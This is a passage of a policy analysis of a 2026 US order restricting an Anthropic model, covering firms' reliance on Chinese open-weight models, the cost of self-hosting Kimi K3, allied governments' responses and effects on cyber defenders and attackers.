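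The report gives examples of how extensively companies can rely on Chinese models. Airbnb's customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash said that replacing one embedded Chinese model could take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading open-model site over a year, though an annual figure can't show whether downloads rose in June.

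Chinese models have received a much smaller share of spending. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, commissioned a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies. The survey found that open models' share of tokens had risen from 11 to 19 per cent in a year, while their share of spending had fallen from 6 to 4 per cent, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳 [Yue], 2026). Chinese models received 89 per cent of the spending on open models, or about 3.6 per cent of the companies' total spending on models.

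Spending understates the use of Chinese models, because Airbnb and DoorDash run them without paying the developers. But Ramp's customers show little sign of replacing American suppliers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the share of AI-buying firms paying for model-serving platforms, which offer open-weight models alongside others, rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 5.8 per cent in June and 6.4 per cent in August. The share grew by roughly 0.3 percentage points a month both before and after the order. In June, 96 per cent of the platforms' users also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

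### Free to download, expensive to run

A foreign firm that wants a model nobody can switch off needs chips as well as weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026), and a computer has to hold all of them in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. Developers can save memory by storing each parameter less precisely, but this may reduce quality. The table shows the minimum number of chips needed to hold the weights alone.

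| Storage per parameter | Memory for the weights | Nvidia H100s (80 GB each) | Gaming cards (32 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 5.6 TB | 70 | 175 |
| 1 byte | 2.8 TB | 35 | 88 |
| Half a byte | 1.4 TB | 18 | 44 |

H100s usually come in servers of eight, so even the smallest version would take three servers. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the 24 chips would cost about $35,000 a month.

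Most firms would do better to pay a host for Kimi K3 than to rent servers and run it themselves. Access through Moonshot's API costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Has China outflanked the U.S. in global AI arms race* (2026). A firm that sends 100 million tokens a month and gets back 20 million would pay $600. Fable 5, at $10 and $50, would cost the same firm $2,000. Renting servers would make sense only if the firm had nearly 60 times as much work, or had data that it couldn't let a host see.

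Low token prices can exaggerate the saving. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens in a comparison where GPT-5.5 used 16,000. At a third of GPT-5.5's price per token, GLM-5.2 would have been only about an eighth cheaper.

Hosted copies also bring back some of the dependence that users hoped to escape. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity (Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). In August it was negotiating for Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host the model in return for up to 30 per cent of the revenue, according to Nolan. A firm in Jakarta that used Kimi K3 through one of those clouds would depend on a company that the US government can give orders to. The firm could move the weights to another host, but only if one had enough spare chips.

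Smaller models offer a slower way to obtain comparable capabilities. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier of no more than a year earlier. If that still holds, someone with a good gaming computer will be able to run an equivalent of Fable 5 by about June 2027. Mozilla found a 23-point gap between single-chip models and the current leader, which is consistent with a lag of up to a year.

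### Allied governments

The first allied reactions were mostly statements of intent. Four days into the shutdown, Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Japan might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences. That would protect Japan from a dispute between Washington and Anthropic, but not from a general restriction on American models. Ten days later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

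The order strengthened the case for South Korea's state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, which had already begun. After the order, Sung Kim, founder of the Korean developer Upstage, called AI a "strategic national asset" and urged the country to become as self-reliant as it could. His company would benefit from more public support.

Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected governments to look at Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada and Chinese open-weight models. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research expected ambitious states in the Middle East to try to build their own models. Around the same time, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre launched Cyber Shield, a plan to use frontier AI in national defence. The plan increases Britain's need for reliable access to frontier models but does not provide that access.

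Instead of training a model from scratch, an allied country could adapt an open-weight one, as private firms already do. Harvey, an American company that makes AI for lawyers, built a model on Kimi K3 and says it beat Fable 5 on complex legal tasks. A ministry could adapt a model for tax law or medical records and keep its own copy, though it would still depend on others for a better base model.

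A guarantee from Washington would be much cheaper, but the settlement of 30 June offered allies none, not even a promise of advance notice.

### Security defenders

Approved American defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for 14 days. Foreign defenders lost it for at least 18 days, because the first exemption covered only named American organisations and their staff. But Anthropic left its older models running, so any Project Glasswing partner that still had Mythos Preview could have continued scanning its software. The partners included institutions in Japan and South Korea, according to Gordon.

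A two-week interruption matters less than a policy of excluding foreigners from each new model. In July, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) asked whether even American defenders had to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones. The choice is harder for hospitals and banks that aren't on an approved list and whose own rules forbid Chinese software.

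### Rival laboratories and attackers

Z.ai benefited most clearly from the shutdown. Its shares rose more than 30 per cent on the first trading day afterwards, according to Gordon, though investors were also reacting to its GLM-5.2 model. The company advertised the model as one that nobody could take away. By the last week of June, GLM-5.2 was the eleventh most used model on Vercel's gateway. Moonshot may have lost a little, if the shutdown interrupted its copying of Fable 5.

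The Chinese military doesn't appear to depend on American services. According to IANS, the House committees found a July tender for an army cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and a separate project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. Units with these requirements couldn't use Fable 5 as a hosted service, so an order restricting access to it would not affect them directly.

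Nobody has published evidence that the order stopped or weakened a criminal attack. In the best-documented later case, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Fable 5 was on sale worldwide by then, so the order had not pushed the attacker towards DeepSeek. The attacker may have preferred a model that was cheap and would not refuse requests. One case can't show what most attackers do, but this one fits the view that many of them don't need frontier models.

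### Data that would show a lasting effect

Vercel, OpenRouter and the large cloud companies could publish Anthropic's weekly share of spending separately for American and foreign customers. Both groups lost Fable 5 for the same 18 days and faced the same prices and the same new Chinese models. If Anthropic's share moved together in the two groups before June and then diverged, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much share it lost because foreign customers feared another order. Suppose its share fell from 40 to 38 per cent among Americans and from 30 to 23 per cent among foreigners. Price and competition could explain about two points of the foreign decline, and the other five would be attributed to fear of another order.

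Figures on switching should cover at least a year and distinguish firms that replaced Anthropic from those that only added a backup. A backup may get almost no use until the next shutdown, so surveys would have to record whether firms had tested theirs and how long a switch would take. If the American government restricts another model, how quickly foreign customers move their work will show whether they prepared.

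Allied governments' budgets are better evidence of lasting change than their speeches. Researchers could compare spending on national models and computing power with plans published before 12 June 2026, and check by the end of 2027 whether ministries use those models and that computing power. A signed agreement requiring Washington to give notice of a restriction and maintain access for allied hospitals, banks and cyber defenders while it lasts would also be a lasting change, and would make the remaining spending less urgent.
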